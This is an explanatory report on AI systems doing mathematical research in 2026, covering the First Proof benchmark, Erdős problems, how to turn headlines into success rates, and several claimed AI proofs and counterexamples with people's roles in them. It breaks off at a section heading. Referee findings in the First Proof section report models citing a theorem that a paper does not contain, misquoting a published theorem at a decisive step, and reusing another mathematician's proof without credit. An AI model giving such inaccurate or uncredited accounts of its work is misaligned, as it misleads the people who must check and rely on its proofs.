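*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) asks for complete proofs, which specialists read. In February 2026 its 11 authors posted ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas from longer papers. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The team put encrypted copies of the answers on the project's website, which committed them to the answers in advance without revealing them to systems that search the web. They released readable copies on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

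That first round produced no official score. When the organisers gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think a single try, the models struggled with many of the questions. Anyone could then take part, using any method. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much mathematicians had coached the AI.

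For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and wrote down in advance how new and how difficult they thought each one was.
2. The contributors tried their problems on several public models, under an arrangement in which the provider stored nothing. They dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work. The models solved none of the final ten within the 30-minute limit.
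3. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours, with no human help. Only publicly available models could take part, alone or inside a harness, which is code that calls models many times and checks their work.
4. Thirty referees met at Harvard and read the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit to reject. The organisers counted the first two ratings as passes.

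A result passes if it needs only minor revisions and fails if it needs major ones. Referees who were unsure had to ask whether they would trust a specialist's repair of the error without checking it.

| System, June 2026 | Passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
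| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, at about 40 times the cost. ProofCouncil did better. On a question about a randomly disturbed heat equation, it found a proof different from the contributors' own and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

The referees' reports also show why checking only final answers is not enough. On the same question, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached the right conclusion, but its proof misquoted a published theorem, replacing "almost everywhere" with "everywhere" at the decisive step. A program that checked only the answer would have accepted it. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, but that paper contains no such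 theorem. The systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hard ones.

Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by adapting his published proof of a related result. Two of them never cited the proof, and one of those reused its labels and terms almost line by line. In June, poor citation did not count as failure as long as the mathematics was right.

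The third round, in October 2026, allowed longer known proofs, of up to 12 pages. It also marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with a solution counting as correct at 0.5 or more, and a system that submitted nothing for a problem scored zero, so a wrong proof could cost more than silence. First Proof (2026) and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) give the results:

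| System, October 2026 | Correct, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra, called directly | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean (academic team) | 4 | — |
| Siege (Anthropic, using Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 | — |
| Humanize (using the open-weight model Kimi K3) | 0 | about $2,000 |

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Writing and citation were still weak, and the referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra among other models, solved two more problems than Astra alone at about 52 times the cost.

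Reports that AI solved "seven of ten" First Proof problems can refer to either round. In June, the four systems passed seven problems between them and the best single system passed six, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best June score as "six or seven", probably because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem that the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed. The October press release apparently counts that problem as a pass, since it describes ProofCouncil's October score of nine as two more than in the previous round.

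Ten problems is a small sample. A system that solves 60% of such problems in the long run would, by luck alone, solve seven or more out of ten about 38% of the time and five or fewer about 37% of the time. OpenAI's rise from five to seven is therefore weak evidence of improvement, especially as the problems and the marking also changed. ProofCouncil's nine is stronger evidence, because such a system would solve at least nine less than 5% of the time.

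First Proof tests only the last stage of research, after someone has found the question and the right concepts. Abouzaid and colleagues consider the earlier stages at least as important, but have no concrete proposal for measuring whether a system can come up with an interesting conjecture or a useful definition.

### The Erdős problems and Tao's record

Tao keeps a public wiki of what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems listed on Bloom's website. The wiki separates full solutions, partial results and cases in which a system found an answer in existing literature. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved between October 2025 and early 2026, mostly through a powerful form of literature search. In October 2025 a mathematician using ChatGPT found a published solution to one problem, and then, with a colleague, solutions to nine more and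 partial solutions to another 11.

Finding a forgotten paper is useful but different from proving something new, and even a new proof needs qualifications. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728 in January 2026, Tao called it a milestone and said the problem was solved "more or less autonomously". He added that the AI had received feedback on a first attempt, that the site's users had to reconstruct what Erdős meant, and that similar results with similar proofs already existed.

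The age of an open problem is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a problem may stay open for 50 years because dozens of specialists failed to solve it or because nobody seriously tried. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones have never had serious study.

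### From a headline to a success rate

An invented example shows how much these distinctions matter. Lab A announces that its model has solved 77 open problems. It tried 1,000, all of them listed as open somewhere:

| Lab A's problems | Tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already published, but overlooked | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Unsolved, and nobody had seriously tried | 200 | 30 | 15% |
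| Unsolved after serious attempts | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 77 | 7.7% |

The first row is contamination, meaning that the answer may have been in the model's training data or available through a web search. Without that row, the lab has 37 new results from 900 attempts, about 4%. Only seven of them are on problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve.

Lab B announces five solutions to Lab A's 77, but it tried only 100 problems, all from the hardest group. Its success rate on that group is 5%, five times Lab A's. Lab B's lead could still be misleading if its staff picked the 100 problems that looked most promising for their model. To settle this, both models would have to try the same problems with the same budget.

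Only a few published results allow this calculation. Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report that their best agent resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every problem attempted, each success cost almost $12,000. The 353 were all the problems that volunteers had by then translated into Lean in a public repository, so the researchers did not choose them for ease. The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, or about 9%. In October 2026 OpenAI also gave the total number of problems when it reported results on 372 of about 4,000. That is 9%, compared with the 45% that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

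*FrontierMath Erdős*, which Epoch released in September 2026, imposes the conditions that the two invented labs lacked. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 open problems on the website for their interest and apparent difficulty. Every system has to prove or disprove the same Lean statements, without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Someone who knew only that AI had been solving Erdős problems all year would probably have guessed a much higher score.

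Mistakes in Lean statements can create false successes, and they are common enough to matter. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) counts 511 corrections to mistranslated statements in a public repository that held 3,604 statements in October 2026. After human review of the dataset's own 50 statements, AI checks still found translation mistakes in 11.

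Another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids Lean by using problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding an object with certain properties. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that such a problem cannot be solved if the object does not exist, so the highest possible score may be below 100%.

Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a fixed list and budget cannot remove contamination. Some of the ideas a proof needs may already be in the literature, and it can be hard to judge whether a model has repeated known work or combined it into something new. Published solutions make contamination worse, as with cap sets. OpenAI's October release included solutions to many of the 68 problems (Epoch AI, 2026), and later models may have been exposed to those proofs.

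## The open problems solved in 2026 and the part people played

Most of the results that made AI mathematics famous in 2026 came from people, usually at labs, choosing well-known open problems and setting strong models to work on them, rather than from benchmarks. They therefore show what the systems can do at their best, not how often they succeed. Four of the results below are objects, or families of objects, that refute a conjecture or settle whether something exists. The others are proofs and algorithms that cover every case.

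### Unit distances beyond the grid

Before May 2026, the best known way to place *n* points so that many pairs are exactly one unit apart was to arrange them in a grid. In a square grid, the point one step right and eight steps up from another is √65 away, because 1² + 8² = 65. The point four right and seven up is the same distance away, because 4² + 7² = 65. Swapping the two numbers or reversing either direction gives more such points, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at this distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, and Erdős used them to get about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. In *Remarks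 on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the combinatorialist Noga Alon recalls that the best proven upper limit was about *n*^(4/3).

OpenAI's model found arrangements of *n* points, for infinitely many values of *n*, with more than *n*^1.014 pairs exactly one unit apart, according to the summary *OpenAI Disproves the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The model replaced the whole numbers behind the grid with an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that people had developed for other purposes. The old grid gives more pairs until *n* is astronomically large, but the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

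According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the internal model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. The technical paper has no human authors. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that Gowers, one of the nine, would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. There was no formal proof at first, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, writes in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that news of one arrived within a week.

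### The Jacobian conjecture

This problem concerns functions that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of a point, into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a function at a point is the factor by which the function changes volumes near that point, with a minus sign if it also turns shapes into their mirror images. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always undo the first. The first function would then never send two different points to the same place. The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension, because a polynomial whose slope is constant is a straight line.

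Two dimensions and above were much harder. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recalls failed proofs by the prominent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, and computations that confirmed the two-dimensional case for polynomials up to degree 100. On 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final, Alpöge posted a three-dimensional counterexample on X. Akhil Mathew, a friend at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem, and Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released to the public a few weeks earlier, had found the function. It fits into one post:

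```
f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that the function sends to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is (0, 0, −1/4), where almost every term vanishes. At the second, (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2:

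```
f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0
```

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), needs no separate calculation, because changing the signs of both *x* and *y* leaves *f*₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of *f*₂ and *f*₃, which are zero. Since three points share an image, the function has no inverse.

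It remains to show that the determinant is constant. Direct calculation works but is long. It is quicker to split the function into two simpler steps, because the determinants of successive steps multiply. Where *x* is not zero, let *r* = 1/*x*, *s* = *y* + 1/*x* and *p* = *f*₃. In these new coordinates the function becomes:

```
f₁ = rs + s² − ps³
f₂ = 2r + 4s − 3ps²
f₃ = p
```

The first step maps (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*r*, *s*, *p*). Since *r* depends only on *x*, and *s* only on *x* and *y*, the determinant is the product of three rates of change: −1/*x*² for *r* as *x* varies, 1 for *s* as *y* varies, and −*x*³ for *p* as *z* varies. Their product is *x*.

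The second step goes from (*r*, *s*, *p*) to the final values and leaves *p* alone, so only *f*₁ and *f*₂ matter. The determinant is the rate of *f*₁ in *r* times the rate of *f*₂ in *s*, minus the rate of *f*₁ in *s* times the rate of *f*₂ in *r*:

```
s(4 − 6ps) − 2(r + 2s − 3ps²) = −2r = −2/x
```

Multiplying the two steps gives *x* × (−2/*x*) = −2. The determinant is a polynomial that equals −2 wherever *x* is not zero, so it equals −2 everywhere.

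The new coordinates also show where the three points come from. Eliminating *r* from the formulas for *f*₁ and *f*₂ gives *f*₃*s*³ − 2*s*² + *f*₂*s* − 2*f*₁ = 0. For a given destination, this is a cubic equation in *s*, which usually has three solutions, each giving a different starting point.

Adding extra coordinates that the function leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open. Anyone who knew some algebra could check the post. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Buzzard says that someone had already checked it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning.

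### Corners of polytopes and the six-dimensional sphere

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a polygon or a cube. Going from one corner of a cube to the opposite one takes three steps along the edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the number of steps needed between any two corners of a polytope never exceeds its number of faces minus its number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeds this limit by about 5%. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture proposes a looser limit, in which the number of steps never exceeds some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions.

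It matters for linear programming, the problem of finding the best choice under many simple limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with a fixed supply of labour and materials. The possible choices form a polytope, and a best choice always lies at a corner. The simplex method, a standard way to find it, moves from corner to corner along the edges. If even the shortest route between two corners can be very long, this method cannot always be fast.

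On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 57-page disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, using a family of polytopes whose longest routes grow faster than any polynomial. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, accepts the result without having read the argument because it came with a Lean certificate. The theorem is stronger than the field had asked for, since the routes remain too long even if a single step can jump between any two corners on a shared face of moderately high dimension. The smallest example has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI.

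The other construction concerns spheres. An ordinary globe can be covered with flat maps that label each point with a single complex number and fit together smoothly where they overlap. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked whether the same is possible for spheres of higher even dimension, with two complex numbers per point in four dimensions, three in six, and so on. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled out every case except six dimensions. An influential 1996 paper claimed that this case was impossible too.

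Alpöge announced on 23 August 2026 that the six-dimensional sphere does have such a structure, and posted a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and that Alpöge agreed. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a clearer account and did the computations needed to convince himself. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced a formal proof of a version of the statement. Experts now think the 1996 paper was wrong.

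### Proofs about whole numbers and primes

The solution to Erdős Problem 1196 is the smallest of the general results. The problem is to find a limit on how densely a set of whole numbers can fill the large numbers if no member divides another. Monash Lens credits the proof to Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur who worked with a large language model and had already helped to solve Problem 728 in January.

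The result about the zeta function began as an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all of the function's nontrivial zeros on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved over many decades that at least 41.6% of them lie there. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. The company published an unusually full account of how this happened:

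1. Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked.
2. Sumner asked it to try again. Over a day and a half Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's arguments. Sumner's messages were mostly of the "keep going" and "believe in yourself" sort.
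3. With a result in hand, Claude had other copies look for counterexamples and prove it again from scratch, and downloaded 54 papers to see whether anybody had found it before.

The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. Claude's proof combines two existing lines of work. The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery introduced methods for studying the zeros. Those methods assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but several mathematicians had recently removed that assumption. The second is a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The decisive step is an inequality that gives a minimum for how many numbers in a list are positive, based on their sum and the sum of their squares. In a simplified version, if the numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of them are positive, however many are negative. In Claude's setting, roughly, zeros on the line correspond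 to positive directions and zeros off it to negative ones.

Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, checked the proof, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. Claude and an Anthropic employee then wrote a formal version in Lean. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*) that the problem had needed a new idea and that the result seemed to supply one, but he saw no way to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof of that hypothesis in November made the new percentage obsolete by showing that all the zeros are on the line.

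In December Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 counts as a whole number, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. Each such system has a class group, a finite collection of elements that measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made predictions about the statistics of these groups. One concerns the elements that give the neutral element when five copies are combined. A class group can have 1, 5, 25 or more of these, and the predicted average across all systems built on the square root of a negative number is exactly 2.

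Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the corresponding statement, with three in place of five, in 1971. For five, nobody had even shown that the average is finite. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the best earlier bound dated from 2000 and that the new proof is 191 pages long. A 70-page companion paper shows, among other things, that a positive share of these number systems have class groups whose size is divisible by three.

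The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind. Two teams of agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work, running on an internal version of Gemini 4. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, where they passed verification without added axioms. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that DeepMind had not released that code by 5 December.

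### A fast algorithm and a proof that none exists

OpenAI released a second result about linear programming on 24 November, this time an algorithm. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work in 1979, mathematicians have had methods that solve every linear program in a reasonable time, but the number of arithmetic steps could depend on how many digits the numbers have. Replacing a cost of 7 by 7.000001 might mean more steps, even with the same number of variables and constraints. The open question was whether an algorithm's step count could depend only on those two numbers. Such an algorithm is called strongly polynomial, and OpenAI's is the first. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the same batch contained a fast method for finding the best strategy in a certain class of games of chance.

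The day before, two labs had proved that no fast method exists for another task, computing the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is closely related to the determinant, which is a sum of products, each with a plus or minus sign. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The permanent uses the same products with only plus signs, so here it is *ad* + *bc*. The minus signs allow shortcuts. For a 30×30 table, standard elimination finds the determinant in tens of thousands of steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes at least a billion. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no fast way to compute the permanent with additions and multiplications. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

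Anthropic published its proof on 23 November, US time, and OpenAI published another less than four hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both show the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's bound is about *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3) and OpenAI's is about *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/4), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Both are far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method. Aaronson considers the proofs similar because each compresses the computation in an elaborate way and then uses diagonalisation, which means building something that differs from every item on a list.

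Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author. Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that an internal research model found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. 新智元 reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that OpenAI's formal proof has about 440,000 lines. No mathematician had read through either argument when the labs released them. Neither settles P versus NP, because ordinary computers can do more with data than add and multiply.

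### Choosing, encouraging, checking

The companies have disclosed different amounts about what people contributed. In the table, a dash means that no figure or description is available.

| Result | Model | People's part in finding it | Cost, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Internal OpenAI model | Chen put the question to the model | — |
| Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Mathew suggested the problem, and Alpöge worked with the model | — |
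| Six-dimensional sphere | Claude | Alpöge worked with the model | — |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, linear programming | Unnamed internal OpenAI model | — | — |
| Erdős Problem 1196 | A large language model | Price worked with the model | — |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Unreleased Claude | Sumner set the task and sent encouragement | 31 million output tokens |
| VP ≠ VNP | Internal Claude, and separately an OpenAI model | — | — |
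| Cohen–Lenstra case | Internal Gemini 4 | Pagano worked with the agents | — |

The empty cells matter most where a lab has the strongest reason to stress the model's independence. Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the prompt or the amount of human steering behind that result. When the Jacobian counterexample appeared, Alpöge had not explained how he prompted the model. He is an expert who has spent a decade using algorithms on such problems, so it would be rash to assume that the model did everything. The zeta result is the best evidence of independence because Anthropic published transcripts and Sumner could not have steered the mathematics.

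People nearly always chose the problem. Buzzard argued in July that choosing the problem is the hard part, and that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions. The zeta result is an exception, since Claude moved from its original question to a related one it could answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw this as evidence that AI can do research in addition to solving the problems people give it. The exception is modest, though, because the share of zeros on the critical line is one of the best-known questions related to the Riemann hypothesis.

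Much of what people write in prompts is meant to make the model work hard enough. The prompt behind another of OpenAI's proofs, which Scientific American examined, told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents. Sutherland described most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the effort that the problem needed. By late 2026, some labs reported even less human involvement. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people contributed only the initial prompt to six papers that Google released on 25 November.

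Much of the remaining human work comes after the discovery. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the arguments for the ten results of August to the company's system, while OpenAI staff prepared the manuscripts and helped with the Lean proofs. In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, which had been an open problem for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, then verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves. Nobody had done this for the six-sphere result, and its write-up was so poor that specialists had to simplify and clarify the proof before they could judge it.

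### Blumberg's objection: a counterexample may teach little

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, was unimpressed by the Jacobian result. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), he says it mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials" and compares it to Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet bearing the message that cancer can be cured. People want to learn something from the answer, and the conjecture had seemed important because a solution promised a better understanding of how such functions behave. Mathew, who had suggested the problem, similarly complained that one could check that the example was correct, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

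The day after the post, A. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples. On 23 July David Speyer explained the construction geometrically, in terms of the lines that touch a plane curve. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts this explanation and uses its idea to build new counterexamples in higher dimensions, with help from Claude on the proofs. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is* (2026) mentions another geometric explanation, which Andy Jiang found with AI one day after the post, and gives a coordinate-free version. The original counterexample also refuted other conjectures that mathematicians had shown to be equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) works out explicit examples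 for some of these.

Blumberg was therefore right about the post but too pessimistic about what people could make of it. The post's brevity helped mathematicians take apart its three lines of algebra, and within four days they had found the structure behind them.

The November counterexample is harder to use in a reply to Blumberg, because nobody will ever examine a polytope with 10^(10^19) dimensions. It still had a useful consequence, a proof that a common trick in linear programming helps, as practitioners had long observed. The trick is to shift the limits of a linear program slightly before solving it. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that this makes the simplex method fast, and the counterexample shows that without some such trick, a method that only moves along edges can be impractically slow. Huiberts nevertheless considers the result's practical relevance limited, since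 real software differs greatly from the simplified model.

The general proofs of the autumn face the same objection, because how much a result teaches seems to depend less on whether it is a counterexample than on whether people can understand it. A theorem that covers every case should teach more than a single example, but only if someone can follow the argument. When the VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared, mathematicians knew that a fast formula for the permanent was impossible, and a computer had checked each step, but nobody had yet read the two long documents that gave the reasons.

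### What kinds of mathematics the models are good at

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published on 12 August 2026, Gowers (2026) discusses the same pattern, observing that nearly all of the most famous problems solved by language models were settled by counterexamples. He names four: the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and two of OpenAI's August results. Those two were the first example of a group that is not "sofic", meaning roughly that finite objects cannot approximate it, and a surprisingly fast-growing bound in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in large structures.

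Gowers mostly rejects the idea that models are particularly good at finding counterexamples, partly because the category is hard to define. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Written in logical symbols, this has nearly the same form as Efim Gluskin's 1981 result that certain geometric spaces can be very far apart, yet everybody regards the first as a theorem and the second as an example. Gowers would also reserve "counterexample" for an object that overturns something people had good reason to believe. Few experts firmly expected every group to be sofic, so he would call OpenAI's group an example.

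Gowers's own explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make a huge number of attempts quickly, so they do well wherever it helps to try many fairly standard ideas. He lists eight ways to look for an example. Four of them suit this style: testing familiar objects, building an object step by step, choosing one at random and choosing a typical one. Three others require judging whether an approach is getting anywhere: leaving parts of the object undecided and letting the proof determine them, trying to prove the opposite and seeing where it fails, and repeatedly correcting a wrong guess.

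Gowers calls this judgement "nose", and it lets a mathematician abandon most branches of a search early. In his experience GPT-5.6 Pro lacked it. The model's answers would describe a question as reduced to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. He suspects that training does not help much, because published proofs leave out the dead ends. But he expected rapid improvement and did not claim that models would never acquire nose. In *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, The Next Web complained that other outlets had wrongly portrayed him as a sceptic.

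The pattern Gowers described did not last the year. Examples continued to appear, including the six-dimensional sphere, the polytopes and the breakdown of a fluid flow in September. But the autumn also brought general theorems at least as famous. Besides the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI proved the sunflower conjecture, about overlaps in large collections of sets, on which Kalai had led an open online collaboration in 2015 and 2016. AI also proved a 2009 conjecture of Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, which rules out large quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data (Aaronson 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

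Perhaps the most striking case is matrix multiplication. Strassen and AlphaEvolve had each lowered the exponent, and OpenAI's model has now found the best possible exponent, which is exactly 9/4. An algorithm that achieves it was released in October, and a proof that no algorithm can do better followed on 24 November. Aaronson had expected a lower bound of this kind to be nearly as hard as P versus NP, and describes the shock in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

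The search explanation has held up better than the pattern. The zeta result fits it closely, since it came after 650 failures and combined published work in a way that specialists could have tried. A repeat of the unit distance result fits too. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on the public model Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same question without internet access and arrived at the same central idea after 15 rounds. A second system is unlikely to find an idea that requires rare insight. The same could be said of the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which share a strategy, although 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond earlier techniques.

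It is harder to tell whether the models have developed a sense of which approaches are promising. A system that proves a deep theorem may have chosen well which approaches to try, or it may have searched on a scale that no person could match. The number of failed attempts and the amount of computing used would help to distinguish the two, but labs have published these figures for few of the results. Gowers suggested giving weaker models, partly shielded from the literature, a carefully designed set of problems and seeing which ones they solve.

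He also said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had considered and set off a burst of activity as people came to understand it. The lower bound for matrix multiplication was surprising, at least to Aaronson. Mathematicians will have to read the proof to find out whether its method is new and whether it will seem natural in hindsight, because a Lean check can't show either.

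## Checking a proof that no person has read: the Riemann hypothesis

A Lean check can show that a theorem is true even when nobody understands the proof. The hardest test of this came on 20 November 2026, with Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but anyone with a large enough computer could check this one. Within a day dozens of people had done so, although nobody, including Alpöge, had mastered the whole argument. The procedure they followed works for any formal proof.

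### What the hypothesis says

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. When *s* = 2, the sum is π²/6, about 1.645. The function extends in a standard way to every complex number except 1. A complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1 and *a* is called the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, the first near 1/2 + 14.13*i*. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these other zeros all have real part 1/2.

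The zeros matter because they control how far the primes differ from their expected distribution. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln *x* is prime. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the true count of 78,498. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at a million is at most about 550, and that this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of *x*. A single zero off the line would allow much larger errors.

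The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends this to relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. One of them, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, governs how evenly the odd primes are split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

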